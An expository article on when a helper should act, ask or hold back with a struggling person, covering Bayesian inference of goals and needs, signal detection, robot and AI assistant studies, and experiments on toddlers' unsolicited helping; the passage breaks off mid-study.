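# When to help a struggling person: acting, asking or holding back

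## The choice a helper faces when someone is struggling

Psychologists, philosophers and designers of robots and software study when to help another person. The decision is simplest when the person asks. If someone is visibly having trouble but has said nothing, an onlooker has to work out what they are trying to do and decide whether to step in. Help is called requested if it follows a request and unsolicited if someone offers or gives it without one. Children give unsolicited help from an early age, and developers now build software assistants that do the same.

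A woman is assembling a shelf from a kit while a friend watches from the sofa. For the past minute she has kept turning the same panel over, holding it against the frame, then taking it away to look at the other side. She has not looked up or spoken to him. He suspects that a row of small holes along one edge should face inwards, but he cannot see the instructions and could easily be wrong.

### What the helper can do

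The friend has five possible responses:

- Do nothing. He goes back to his book and leaves the shelf to her.
- Wait and watch. He stays quiet but keeps an eye on the panel, ready to speak if she starts forcing a screw.
- Ask a clarifying question, which is a question about what she wants: "Is that the top or the middle shelf?"
- Make an offer, which is a question about whether help is welcome: "Shall I hold that?"
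- Act. He tells her that the holes face inwards, or he takes the panel and turns it round himself.

To intervene is to try to help by doing or saying something the person can notice. Both kinds of question count as interventions because she has to stop and answer. Doing nothing and waiting are both forms of holding back, and they look identical to her. They differ because a helper who is waiting keeps watching, whereas a man reading his book will not notice when the wood begins to split. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of software that takes the initiative in helping, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) mathematically define the value of silence to include the option to observe further and step in later.

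The clarifying question and the offer resolve different doubts. If she answers "the middle one", he knows more about the shelf but almost nothing about whether she wants him involved. A yes to "Shall I hold that?" means he is welcome, though he still doesn't know where the panel goes. Advice on disability etiquette addresses the problem of not knowing how to help by letting the person direct the helper once an offer is accepted. United Spinal's *Disability Etiquette Guide* tells readers to ask before they help and, if the person accepts, to follow the person's instructions. Colgate University's *Disability Etiquette / Communication Considerations* shortens this to "Approach, Ask, Assist" and adds that the helper should not take offence at a refusal.

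Acting ranges from making a remark about the holes, which she can ignore, to screwing in a panel, which takes work to undo. Software designers divide up the options differently. Tang and colleagues use four modes (silent, ask, assist and act). Their "ask" covers both clarifying questions and requests for authorisation, assisting means giving information or a suggestion that the person can reject, and acting means changing something in the world. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) uses only Silence, Ask and Assist, with explicit requests on a separate path. Its "Ask" corresponds to an offer in the list above.

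### Goal, need, wish for help and permission

Which response is best depends on several facts about the woman that are easy to run together.

Her goal is the outcome she is trying to bring about, and her effort is the usual evidence for it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that the primitive sign of wanting is "trying to get". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this remark but adds that a person can want something without trying to get it at that moment. If the woman puts the panel down and stares out of the window, she may still want the shelf.

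She has a need if, without help, she will not reach her goal or will reach it only with much greater difficulty, so what she needs depends on the goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, many claims about need are incomplete until someone supplies the goal. "Mary needs a hat", for example, doesn't state what the hat is for, which might be to avoid sunburn. The woman needs to know which way the holes face if she wants to finish the shelf, but not if she is only checking the panel for scratches before she returns the kit to the shop. Some philosophers, including Brian Barry, hold that every claim of need works this way, so that only the goals matter. David Wiggins disagrees and sets apart the things people must have to avoid harm. For example, if the half-built frame begins to tip towards her, nobody has to ask why she needs someone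 to catch it.

A struggling person wants help if she would welcome it now. This is different from giving permission, which makes it acceptable for a friend to do something specific that he would otherwise have a duty not to do, such as handling her belongings. *Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) describes this kind of consent as releasing other people from duties.

Each of these can be present without the next:

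- A goal without a need: she is comparing the panel with the diagram, slowly, and will have it in place in another half minute.
- A need without a wish for help: she is about to fix the panel back to front and will have to take the whole frame apart, but she bought the kit to find out whether she could build it alone.
- A wish for help without permission: the missing screws are in her desk drawer, and she would be delighted to find them beside her, but she has never told her friend that he may open the drawer.

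The middle case calls for different treatment when the person doesn't want what they need because they haven't seen that it matters. If the woman doesn't realize that the panel is back to front, she may want help once her friend mentions it. But if she knows she may have to start again and prefers that to being told, mentioning it spoils what she was doing.

Philosophers have not settled whether a strong enough wish amounts to permission. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* describes a long-standing three-way split between those who think consent is a state of mind, those who think it is a form of behaviour and those who combine the two. The friend on the sofa can leave the question open for most purposes, because he can only judge the woman's state of mind by what she says and does. In Tang and colleagues' model for software, a system may guess at a person's goals and needs, but it keeps permission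 in a separate record that changes only when the person verifiably grants, alters or withdraws it. Accepting a suggestion does not change that record. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of glasses that observe what the wearer is doing, makes a similar distinction. The glasses may need to look again at an ambiguous object, but they may need explicit authorisation to operate a connected device. By watching for longer, the friend could learn which panel the woman is holding, but that would not entitle him to open her drawer.

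He might open the drawer anyway, for her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers an analysis under which this is paternalistic if it interferes with her liberty or autonomy, she has not consented, and he does it only because he believes it will benefit her. Opening the drawer because he is tired of watching would be rude, but not paternalistic under that analysis.

### Revising a guess with Bayes' rule

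The friend cannot observe need directly, so he has to work with probabilities. His belief, in the technical sense, is the set of probabilities he gives to the things he cannot see. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) reduces the rule to a slogan, that the new probability equals the old probability times predictive power. The version in terms of odds is the easiest to use:

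new odds of need = old odds of need × (probability of the evidence if she needs help ÷ probability of the evidence if she does not)

Suppose he estimates from similar afternoons that she needs help with 20 panels in every 100. Suppose also that she spends a full minute turning the panel over in 80% of the cases where she needs help and 20% of the cases where she doesn't. Before he sees her do this, the odds that she needs help are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A full minute of turning is four times as likely if she needs help as if she doesn't, so he multiplies the odds by four and gets 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

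Counting panels gives the same answer. Of the 20 panels she needs help with, 16 involve a minute of turning, and so do 16 of the other 80. He has seen the minute of turning, so this panel is one of those 32, and she needs help with half of them. The sign is fairly strong, but it raises the chance that she needs help only to 50%, because she needs it with just 20 of the 100 panels. A stranger who started from even odds and read the sign the same way would end at 4 to 1, or 80%. People can agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still reach different conclusions if they started from different odds.

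He can update his beliefs about her goal in the same way. Suppose he thinks the panel could be the top, the middle shelf or the base, and she then screws a different piece into the bottom of the frame. Following the method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, he lowers the probability that the panel is the base to zero and scales up the other two probabilities until they sum to one, keeping their ratio the same.

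### Weighing outcomes by expected value

To decide what to do, he needs some idea of how good or bad each result would be, as well as the 50% probability. The expected value of a choice is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected value. The numbers below represent how well things turn out for the woman, on a scale from 0 to 10. This comparison leaves out waiting and asking for now.

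| | She needs help | She does not need help |
|---|---|---|
| He turns the panel round for her | 8 | 3 |
| He leaves her to it | 2 | 10 |

With even chances, turning the panel is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5. Leaving her to it is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. Leaving her to it is slightly better, so he should stay where he is.

Suppose the panel is glass, and she will probably crack it if she needs help and gets none. The 2 becomes a 0, the expected value of leaving her to it falls to 5, and he should get up. His belief and the order of the four outcomes from best to worst are the same as before, and only the size of one gap has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain, where two sets of values that rank the outcomes identically lead to opposite advice about whether to carry it. Tang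 and colleagues apply the point to software. A system that estimates only how likely it is that someone needs help does not have enough information to decide whether to intervene, because at the same probability a poor suggestion or a risky action can make intervening the worse choice. Likewise, a friend who is bad with furniture should lower his 8, because his help is worth less.

The scores are meant to be hers, but he fills them in. A man who likes to be useful may well put 5 where she would put 3, and that alone would make him cross the room to help. There is also no agreed scale for weighing his discomfort at watching against her annoyance at the interruption. Comparing one person's values with another's is an old problem in the theory, and the arithmetic doesn't solve it.

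### Intruding and failing to help

The friend can intrude by stepping in when she does not need or want help, or he can fail to help when she needs it and would have welcomed it. Intruding can take up her time, reduce her control over the task and perhaps lower her confidence, and researchers have tried to measure these effects. If he fails to help, she has to take the shelf apart or ends up with cracked glass.

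Psychologists explain such errors with signal detection theory, a general account of how people decide from uncertain signs. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour on a scan. Reporting a tumour that is not there is a false alarm, and overlooking a real one is a miss. The radiologist reports a tumour whenever the impression of one is stronger than some cut-off, which Heeger calls the criterion. A low criterion catches nearly every tumour but sends many healthy people for surgery, and raising it to spare them means missing more tumours.

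The friend could let her struggle for a set length of time before he helps. The following table continues the example of 100 panels with made-up figures. The example is simplified so that she welcomes help whenever she needs it.

| He steps in after | Panels where he helps, out of 20 | Panels where he fails to help, out of 20 | Panels where he intrudes, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 19 | 1 | 48 |
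| 1 minute | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 minutes | 8 | 12 | 2 |

No row is free of mistakes. Long struggles are more common when she needs help, but she takes a minute over some panels she would have solved alone and gives up quickly on others she would never have solved. As long as the struggle times for these two groups overlap, waiting longer means fewer intrusions but more failures. Choosing a row is therefore a matter of values. Heeger notes that two doctors with equal training and the same scan can still disagree, because one worries more about a late diagnosis and the other about needless surgery.

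Better information reduces both errors together. Heeger's measure of it, d′, is the distance between the two groups divided by their spread, so it rises as the overlap shrinks. To get better information, a radiologist can order a second scan. The friend can look at the picture on the box, or notice whether she is trying new positions or repeating one that has already failed. He can also ask her, which may tell him more than either but would interrupt her.

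Counting errors is harder than the table suggests. Tang and colleagues propose that evaluators report false interventions per hour of observation, counting an intervention as false when the person had no need. By that measure, correctly finishing the shelf for a woman who very much wanted to build it herself is not an error. This is one reason to record rejections and the burden on the person as well, which they also recommend. They add that a system that learns from experience can observe when a poor suggestion is rejected, but when it stays silent it cannot observe whether the person needed help. The friend has a similar problem, because he will hear at once if he takes the panel out of her hands at the wrong moment, but if he stays on the sofa and she rebuilds the frame by herself, he may never learn that she wanted his help.

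## What a struggle reveals about goals, needs and wishes

The woman has not yet put the panel where it belongs, but her friend still has a fair idea of what she is trying to do. From an early age, people can work out a goal from failed attempts. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995), 18-month-old children watched an adult try and fail to do something with a toy. He pulled on both ends of a dumbbell designed to come apart in the middle, but one hand slipped off. He tried to hang a nylon loop on a prong and dropped it to the left, then to the right, then too low. He made three attempts with each of five toys, without showing in words or expression that he had failed, and put each toy in front of the child after the third attempt.

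Forty children took part, in four groups of ten, and each group had 50 trials. Children who saw only failed attempts completed the intended act in 40 trials, and those who saw the adult succeed completed it in 38. Children who saw no demonstration completed it in 12, and those who watched the adult handle the toys in some unrelated way completed it in 10. Children of this age readily copy pointless movements, and nine of the ten who saw the unrelated handling did so. The children who saw failures could therefore have copied them, but they went straight to the intended result, in about five seconds on average.

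Meltzoff then repeated the dumbbell test with 60 other children. Half saw a person's hands slip off the ends, and half saw a pair of mechanical pincers trace the same path. After watching the person, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% after watching the machine, so the movement alone was not enough to show the goal. Meltzoff did not conclude that the children were thinking about the adult's mind, because the data can't rule out that they only saw that the action had a goal. The toy was also theirs to play with by then, so pulling it apart doesn't show whether they thought the adult wanted help.

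### Inverse planning

Someone who plans starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning runs this in the other direction, from what a person does to the goal that would make sense of it. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, trace the approach to work by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum in 2009. It has four steps:

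1. List the possible goals and give each a starting probability.
2. For each goal, work out how likely a roughly sensible person would be to take each available action.
3. Watch what the person does, and multiply each goal's probability by the probability it gave to that action.
4. Rescale the results so that they sum to one, and repeat with the next action.

Steps 3 and 4 are Bayes' rule. Step 2 supplies the numbers that the rule needs, and it depends on what "roughly sensible" means. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a common definition:

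probability of an action, given a goal = exp(−β × cost of the shortest route that starts with it) ÷ the sum of the same term over all available actions

The number β sets how reliably the person takes the shorter route. If β is zero, she is equally likely to take any action whatever her goal, so watching her reveals nothing about it. If β is very large, she almost always takes the shortest route.

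Suppose the friend thinks the panel is equally likely to be the top or the middle shelf. The middle shelf rests on pegs and the top one needs screws. She can reach for either, and she chooses the pegs. If she is fitting the middle shelf, starting with the pegs takes four steps and starting with the screws takes six, because she would have to put the screws back. For the top shelf, the two numbers swap. With β at 1, the formula gives a 0.88 probability that she reaches for the pegs if the panel is the middle shelf and 0.12 if it is the top. The odds on the middle shelf therefore rise from even to about 7 to 1. With β at 0.5, they rise only to 2.7 to 1, because a careless person's actions are weaker evidence.

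### When people plan badly

The formula allows for slips, such as reaching for the wrong packet. But it scores each route as if the person had thought them all through to the end, and it goes wrong when she hasn't.

Alanqary and colleagues showed people animations of a character in a maze with three coloured gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one animation, the character wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second. Viewers identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that the character would never reach it. A standard model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, which was now the only gem the character could reach without a key. The model assumed that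 the character planned ahead, and a character who had planned ahead to get the red gem would not have wasted the key, so the model treated the mistake as evidence against the true goal.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, had already proposed fixing this by assuming a more limited planner. The person in their model plans some way ahead, carries out that partial plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. How far ahead she searches varies at random, with very short and very long searches both unlikely. The program tracks many hypotheses at once, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After every action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action, drops those that keep failing, and extends any plan that has run out. A short-sighted person would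 open the nearest door if she wanted the gem behind it, so the wasted key is now evidence for the right goal.

In a pilot with eight people, this method's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with human judgements across ten paths through the maze, six of which were inefficient or failed. The correlation for the older kind of model was 0.51. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method on paths that five people had produced. Three quarters of the way through a path, the method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a block-stacking task, which had five.

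People can also be briefly confused about their goal. In the block-stacking task, one character spells "paer" before correcting it to "pear". Observers understood at once, while the standard model rated "reap" as more likely, which was fewer moves away. Alanqary and colleagues therefore allowed for muddled goals and slips of the hand as well as short-sighted plans. Their full model correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 in the maze task (18 people), where they left out muddled goals, and at 0.86 in the block task (27 people). When slips of the hand were the only mistakes, simpler models did slightly better.

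In the same study's block task, people were good at inferring the goals but correctly described slips of the hand only 20% of the time. So a helper can know what someone wants without knowing what has gone wrong. The friend may be certain that the panel is the middle shelf but not notice that it is back to front.

### Signs that someone is stuck

An observer who sees the whole maze can tell that the character will fail. The friend cannot see the instructions, so he has to judge the woman's need from her behaviour. Wilson, Aung and Boucher (2021) tried to automate this judgement in *Enabling a Social Robot to Process Social Cues*. They asked 21 people to build a Lego pterodactyl from a black-and-white photograph while a robot sat across the table and a researcher next door controlled what it said. The team hid one piece in a pouch to make sure that people needed help. An annotator gave every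 second of video one of five labels.

| Label | What the person is doing | Should the robot help? |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | Progressing steadily, or working actively on a problem | No |
| Level 0 | Making no progress, but showing no sign of needing help | No |
| Level 1 | Pausing, or looking back and forth between picture and model | Not yet |
| Level 2 | Aware of a problem and trying to solve it with the picture or other pieces | Yes |
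| Level 3 | Asking the robot, having found nothing else that works | Yes |

The robot's software checked whether people turned to look at the robot or glanced between it and the task. These two gaze patterns caught only 7% and 4%, respectively, of the moments when people needed help, while a component that classified the person's words caught 76%. Combining gaze and speech over a series of recent readings raised this to 81%, and 77% of the combined system's alarms were correct. However, part of the speech component's success came from recognising people who had already asked for help, because Level 3 consists of spoken requests. The labels also came from a single annotator and agreed only moderately with participants' own reports of whether they had needed help beyond the missing piece.

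Lack of progress is another cue. Reneau and Wilson (2020), in *Supporting User Autonomy with Multimodal Fusion*, used recordings of 16 people sorting pills into an organiser and tracked how many steps each person had left. Someone who keeps repeating a failed attempt has as many steps left as before. This cue detected 44% of the moments when people needed help, more than gaze or keywords did, and 63% of its alarms were correct. But it requires software that has a model of the task and tracks the person's progress accurately. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* reports that Satori, an assistant that tracks the wearer's steps, can miss hand movements, lose track of the current step and repeatedly ask for the same confirmation.

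Silence is weak evidence that someone is managing. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025) had 20 people build a 3D puzzle alongside a robot arm, again with one piece hidden. Participants could call a human assistant in another room at any time. They showed signs of needing help for 28% of the task on average, mostly the pauses and glances of Level 1. They took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask for help after realising they needed it, and two never asked. Thirteen of the 20 mentioned a fear of bothering the other person, and seven mentioned a fear of being judged.

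No single cue is enough to establish what a struggling person needs or wants. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), a study of AI assistants that follow the user's eyes, recommends that the system treat gaze patterns as hypotheses about need, confirm them with the user, and make them easy to reject.

### False beliefs that get in the way

A false belief can also lead a person into trouble before she shows any sign of it. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems help at the right moment by putting an AI-controlled robot in simulated homes where people hold false beliefs or have goals they haven't mentioned. The robot observes continuously and can act or do nothing at each step. An earlier test, MindPower, showed models a complete video before they responded, so it could not measure timing.

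In one episode, a man called David is wrong about where an apple is. At first the robot should do nothing, because the mistake isn't affecting what he is doing. Once he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot should fetch it from the refrigerator. Zhang and colleagues scored timely intervention as the share of episodes requiring help in which the robot stepped in within an allowed window. They scored correct silence as the share of episodes that didn't require help in which the robot did nothing throughout.

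| System | Timely intervention | Correct silence |
|---|---|---|
| MindClaw (their own system) | 35.71% | 99.90% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05% | 94.27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% |
| OneThinker | 0.00% | 100.00% |

OneThinker did nothing in any episode, so it scored perfectly on staying silent. Averaging that with its score for helping would give it 50%, so the two scores have to be read separately. MindClaw keeps one record of where objects are and another of where each person believes they are, and before acting it checks whether a mismatch is blocking the task. It still missed almost two thirds of the occasions for help and completed only 14.36% of the tasks. Without the record of beliefs, it completed none. Successors to the general-purpose models in the comparison may do better.

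Waiting until a false belief blocks the task works in the case of David's apple, since he loses only a few moments. It works less well for the woman building the shelf. If she wrongly believes that the holes face outwards, she can still screw the panel in, and she won't be blocked until the next piece doesn't fit. By then she will have to take the frame apart, so she needs help earlier. The scoring also doesn't account for whether David would rather find the apple himself.

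### From goal to wish

The friend can now separate three judgements. Suppose the woman has started trying the same two positions again, and he estimates that:

- the probability that he has read her goal correctly is 0.9
- if he has, the probability that she is stuck and not just thinking is 0.7
- if she is stuck, the probability that she would welcome help now is 0.5

The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315. In 1,000 moments like this one, he would be right about the goal in 900. She would be thinking in 270 of those and stuck in the other 630, and she would welcome help in 315 of the 630.

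He can multiply the numbers because each assumes that the previous judgement was correct. The 0.5, for example, has to describe people stuck on something like this shelf, because how people feel about help in general could be quite different. The product also doesn't cover every kind of help she might welcome, such as someone holding the frame while she is still thinking.

He is 90% confident about her goal, but the chance that she both needs and wants help towards it is only 0.315. Being certain of the goal would raise that chance only to 0.35, whereas increasing the last number from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.567. Whether 0.315 is enough to justify stepping in depends on how good or bad each outcome would be.

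The last number is the hardest to estimate from outside. In San Martin and colleagues' interviews, 14 of the 20 participants preferred to ask a human for help, and six preferred to receive it without asking. Putting 6 in 20, or 0.3, into the chain lowers the product to 0.189. Eleven liked the idea of a robot that helped unasked, and using 11 in 20 instead would raise the product to about 0.35. They had only imagined the robot, and a general preference is not the same as a wish at a particular moment. Still, the same struggle may call for different estimates depending on whether a person or a robot is watching.

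### A puzzle solver, a learner and a change of plan

Suppose the woman is doing a crossword and her pen hasn't moved for four minutes. Her goal is very clear, so the friend puts the first number, the chance that he has it right, at 0.95. But she may be sitting still because she is thinking. Wilson and colleagues classed people who were making no progress as in flow if they were actively working towards a solution. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (2022) includes a level called hesitation, when the person's flow may have broken but they may not need help yet. If the friend puts the chance that she is stuck at 0.3 and the chance that she would then welcome the answer at 0.1, the product of the three numbers is under 3%.

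The helper also needs a more exact description of her goal. Giving her the answer helps if she wants a completed grid, but makes her goal impossible if she wants to solve the crossword herself. Her pen strokes would be much the same with either goal. Inverse planning can still distinguish the two if the solutions are on the back page, because someone who only wanted a full grid would take the much easier route of copying them. The longer she leaves the page unturned, the more likely it is that she wants to solve the puzzle herself.

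A stuck learner may want some help but not the full solution. Seven of San Martin and colleagues' participants preferred hints to complete help. Five wanted the robot to point to the right piece, and two wanted only a general hint, such as being told that they were going in the wrong direction. The third number therefore depends on the kind of help. If a learner would welcome a hint with probability 0.8 and a full solution with probability 0.2, and the first two numbers stay the same, the products are 0.504 for the hint and 0.126 for the solution. There may be another reason to prefer the hint, since *From Gaze to Guidance* cites research in which prompting people to recall or explain something did more to help them apply it elsewhere.

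A silent change of goal is harder to handle because it disrupts the whole chain. Halfway through, the woman might decide that the pieces would make a better bench than shelf, when her friend already puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the shelf. If each of her next actions is three times as likely for a bench as for a shelf, he will reach even odds after two actions and favour the bench after the third, provided he has thought of a bench at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program chooses from a fixed list of goals and assumes that the person keeps the same one throughout. Alanqary and colleagues allow the goal to change, but only as a temporary confusion about the original. The program in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* can propose new goals as it processes each action. When someone stacks an "i" on an "n", it proposes the word "pink", and it can look for other words if the next letter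 doesn't fit.

Until the friend thinks of the bench, his mistake about her goal also makes her seem to need help when she doesn't. She takes out screws and removes panels, which increases the number of steps left to finish the shelf, and by that measure she is in serious trouble. Similarly, in San Martin and colleagues' study, some participants who were stuck broke up the pieces and built something entirely different from the model. They were visibly frustrated, and may have been giving up on the old goal more than taking up a new one. An observer who saw them only break up the pieces could not tell which they were doing.

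## How young children help without being asked

If a stranger drops a marker and can't reach it, an 18-month-old will often fetch it before anyone says anything. Early researchers watched small children join in with cleaning up, but without a comparison they could not tell whether the children were helping or just enjoying themselves. Psychologists have since run controlled experiments, but they still disagree about why young children help.

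### Dropped markers and closed cabinets

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), Warneken and Tomasello showed 24 children aged 18 months ten situations involving a man they had just met. Each situation had two versions, one in which the man had a problem and a control in which much the same thing happened but nothing was wrong. The table gives an example of each of the four types of task.

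| Type of task | He has a problem | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Object out of reach | He drops a marker by accident and cannot reach it | He throws the marker on the floor on purpose |
| Physical obstacle | He wants to put magazines in a cabinet, but his hands are full and he bumps into the closed doors | He bumps into the doors while lifting the magazines onto the top of the cabinet |
| Wrong result | A book slips off a stack as he tries to add it | He puts the book down next to the stack |
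| Wrong means | A spoon falls through a small hole in a box, and he gropes for it through the hole, unaware of a flap in the side | He throws the spoon into the box on purpose |

Each child saw five tasks with a problem and the other five without, so every comparison was between 12 children who saw the man in trouble and 12 who did not. When he was in trouble, he looked only at the object for ten seconds, then looked back and forth between the object and the child for ten more, and for the last ten he also named the problem, for example by saying "My marker!" He never asked for help, and he did not praise or reward children who gave it.

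In six of the ten tasks, including at least one of each type, children did the helpful thing significantly more often when there was a problem. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once, but each had five chances, so this doesn't mean that nearly all toddlers help nearly all the time. Children took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of the helping acts came in the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at the child or mentioned the problem.

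Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three human-raised chimpanzees between three and four and a half years old, with a familiar caretaker in the man's place. In the five reaching tasks, each chimpanzee could fetch up to 13 objects in each version. Alex fetched five when the caretaker needed them and none in the control, Alexandra ten and three, and Annet nine and none. They took 12.9 seconds on average, longer than the children. None helped reliably with obstacles, wrong results or wrong means, even in two extra tasks that made the problem more obvious. An outstretched arm makes the goal easy to recognize, and Warneken and Tomasello suggest that chimpanzees are willing to help but less able to see what kind of help a situation calls for.

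### What the controls rule out

If the children had fetched the marker because they enjoy fetching, or from a habit of putting things back, they would also have fetched it after the man threw it down. The controls rule out both explanations. They also show that 18-month-olds respond differently to accidents and deliberate acts, which fits Meltzoff's finding that children of this age can infer a person's goal from a failed attempt.

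These results are weaker evidence of why children help, because the two versions differ in several ways at once. Unlike the man who threw the marker away, the man who dropped it wants it, strains for it, is visibly failing and can't get it alone. The child could be responding to any of these differences, or could be hoping for something in return.

Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, tested whether a reward affects helping in 36 children aged 18 months and 36 chimpanzees born in the wild. One experimenter took a pen (a stick, for the chimpanzees) from another and left it where only the child or chimpanzee could get it. The owner either reached for the object or just looked at it. She held either a reward, such as a piece of banana or toy cubes for a game, or nothing. Both species handed the object over more often when the owner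 was reaching, and the reward made no difference. When the owner reached, 16 of 18 children and 12 of 18 chimpanzees helped at least once.

The researchers then retested those who had helped, with obstacles in the way and no rewards. Both species went on helping, but now equally often whether or not the owner was reaching for the object. Warneken and colleagues think the helpers had learned in the first experiment that the owner wanted the object. That is plausible, but a child who had only learned a routine of handing over pens would behave the same way.

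Rewards can even reduce helping. In *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello describe an experiment in which 20-month-olds who had received material rewards for helping went on to help less than children who had received none. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, in which people rewarded for something they already liked doing may come to see it as something they do for the reward. The timing of the reward seems to matter. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* contrasts this result with an older study by Guttmann and colleagues, who promised four- and five-year-olds a reward in advance and found that more of them helped. The children in the two studies were of very different ages, but a reward could plausibly increase helping at first and reduce it later.

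Children who help in the laboratory without a reward may have been rewarded for helping before. Michael and Székely (2017), in *Goal Slippage*, cite Dahl's finding that families commonly encourage children aged 11 to 25 months to help at home and praise them when they do. Hammond tested 61 children aged 18 to 24 months and found that only one measure, how parents supported them in doing chores, was related to whether they helped an experimenter. Encouragement at the time seems to matter less. Warneken and Tomasello (2013), in *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children*, found that two-year-olds helped a stranger about as much whether a parent sat passively or urged them to help.

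### Accidents that nobody has noticed

In all these tasks the adult at least shows an interest in the object. Warneken (2013) removed that cue in *Young children proactively remedy unnoticed accidents* by having an adult drop something without noticing while the child was busy with their own task. Children stepped in more often than when the adult had dropped it on purpose, and they did so more often with age between 21 and 31 months.

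In a second experiment, the adult did not notice the accident in either condition, so the children's only clue was what the adult had done before. According to *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* (Aime, Broesch and colleagues, 2017), the children had earlier watched the adult either pick up a fallen can or leave it on the floor. When the adult had wanted the can back, 33% of children at 22 months, 50% at 25 months and 75% at 28 months returned one at least once. Aime and colleagues repeated the test with 19 children aged two to five in subsistence-farming villages on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu. These children also helped more when the adult had made her intentions clear than when she had left them ambiguous. The sample is small, but the result makes it less likely that only children in rich industrial societies help in this way.

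These children saw no struggle, so they had to infer the need from the situation and from what the adult had wanted moments earlier. They cannot have been obeying a request, because there was none. Michael and Székely raise the possibility, however, that a child may expect the adult to notice the can at any moment and look for help.

### Wanting an object and needing help to get it

A person can want something without needing help to get it. Paulus (2019), in *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*, argues that Warneken and Tomasello's controls do not separate wanting something from needing help, since the man who threw the marker away neither wanted it nor needed help with it. Paulus therefore presented each child with two adults who wanted the same thing and showed it in the same way, but only one needed help.

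In one of his six tasks, each adult had a xylophone, and a drumstick lying between them fell to the floor. One adult had other drumsticks beside her and the other had none. For the next half minute, both repeatedly leaned towards the fallen drumstick with a longing expression and sat back in disappointment. In another task, each adult was building a tower and dropped the last block, which landed beside one of them and out of reach of the other.

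Paulus tested 101 children, about half of them around 18 months old and the rest around three and a half years old. The totals below are the sums of his counts for the six tasks.

| Age | Helped the adult in need | Helped the other adult | Helped neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 30 | 40 | 202 |
| 3.5 years | 88 | 62 | 142 |

The older children moderately preferred the adult in need, but about two fifths of their help went to someone who could have managed without it. The younger ones showed no reliable preference, though in the three tasks where one adult already had plenty of the item, they leaned towards helping her. Paulus suggests they may like to put similar things together.

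The result for the younger group is less secure. Only 20 of them helped in any task, and they helped in about a quarter of the trials overall. They nearly always looked at both adults, but a child can look at a pile of drumsticks without understanding why it matters. They may also have recognised need without being able to compare two people, since choosing between two people who both look disappointed is harder than deciding whether to help one. Paulus fairly answers that no current theory predicts this pattern and that someone would have to test it separately, but it remains possible.

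Hobbs and Spelke (2015) found evidence of other limits at this age when they compared children of 14 and 24 months. The older children could use what an adult had reached for earlier to work out which object to hand over, but the younger ones handed over only what the adult was reaching for at that moment.

By four or five, children also consider that a person in difficulty may cope alone. In *Does he need help or can he help himself?*, Kim, Sodian and Paulus (2014) showed 51 children short scenes in which one puppet had a problem, such as dropping a clothespin and failing to reach it, while another looked on. They then asked the children how the story should continue. Children of three and a half usually said that the second puppet would help. Children of four and a half and five and a half were about as likely to say that the first puppet would solve the problem alone as that the second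 would help. The four-and-a-half-year-olds mostly explained their answers by what the puppets were able to do.

Kim and colleagues think that older children better understand what other people can do, and that as they become more independent, they may expect others to be independent too. They also suggest that three-year-olds simply receive more help themselves. The groups had only 15 to 20 children each, and the difference between the youngest and the oldest fell just short of statistical significance. Predicting that someone will manage is also easier than sitting still while they try.

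### Concern for the person, or something simpler

Warneken and Tomasello see early helping as a sign of concern for others. Critics, including Paulus, suspect that toddlers have simpler motives. Toddlers may enjoy doing things with other people, want to see an action completed once they have recognised its goal and adopted it as their own, or dislike seeing things out of place. Any of these motives could lead a child to carry a marker across the room, so watching what children do is not enough to tell which motive they have.

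Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012), in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, measured children's pupils, which widen when a person is aroused. They showed 36 two-year-olds an adult who dropped a crayon or the last can for a tower and tried to reach it but couldn't. A third of the children were free to help. Parents held the others back, and half of those children saw another adult return the object while the rest saw nobody help. The researchers compared the size of each child's pupils before and after the incident, while the child looked at the same neutral pictures.

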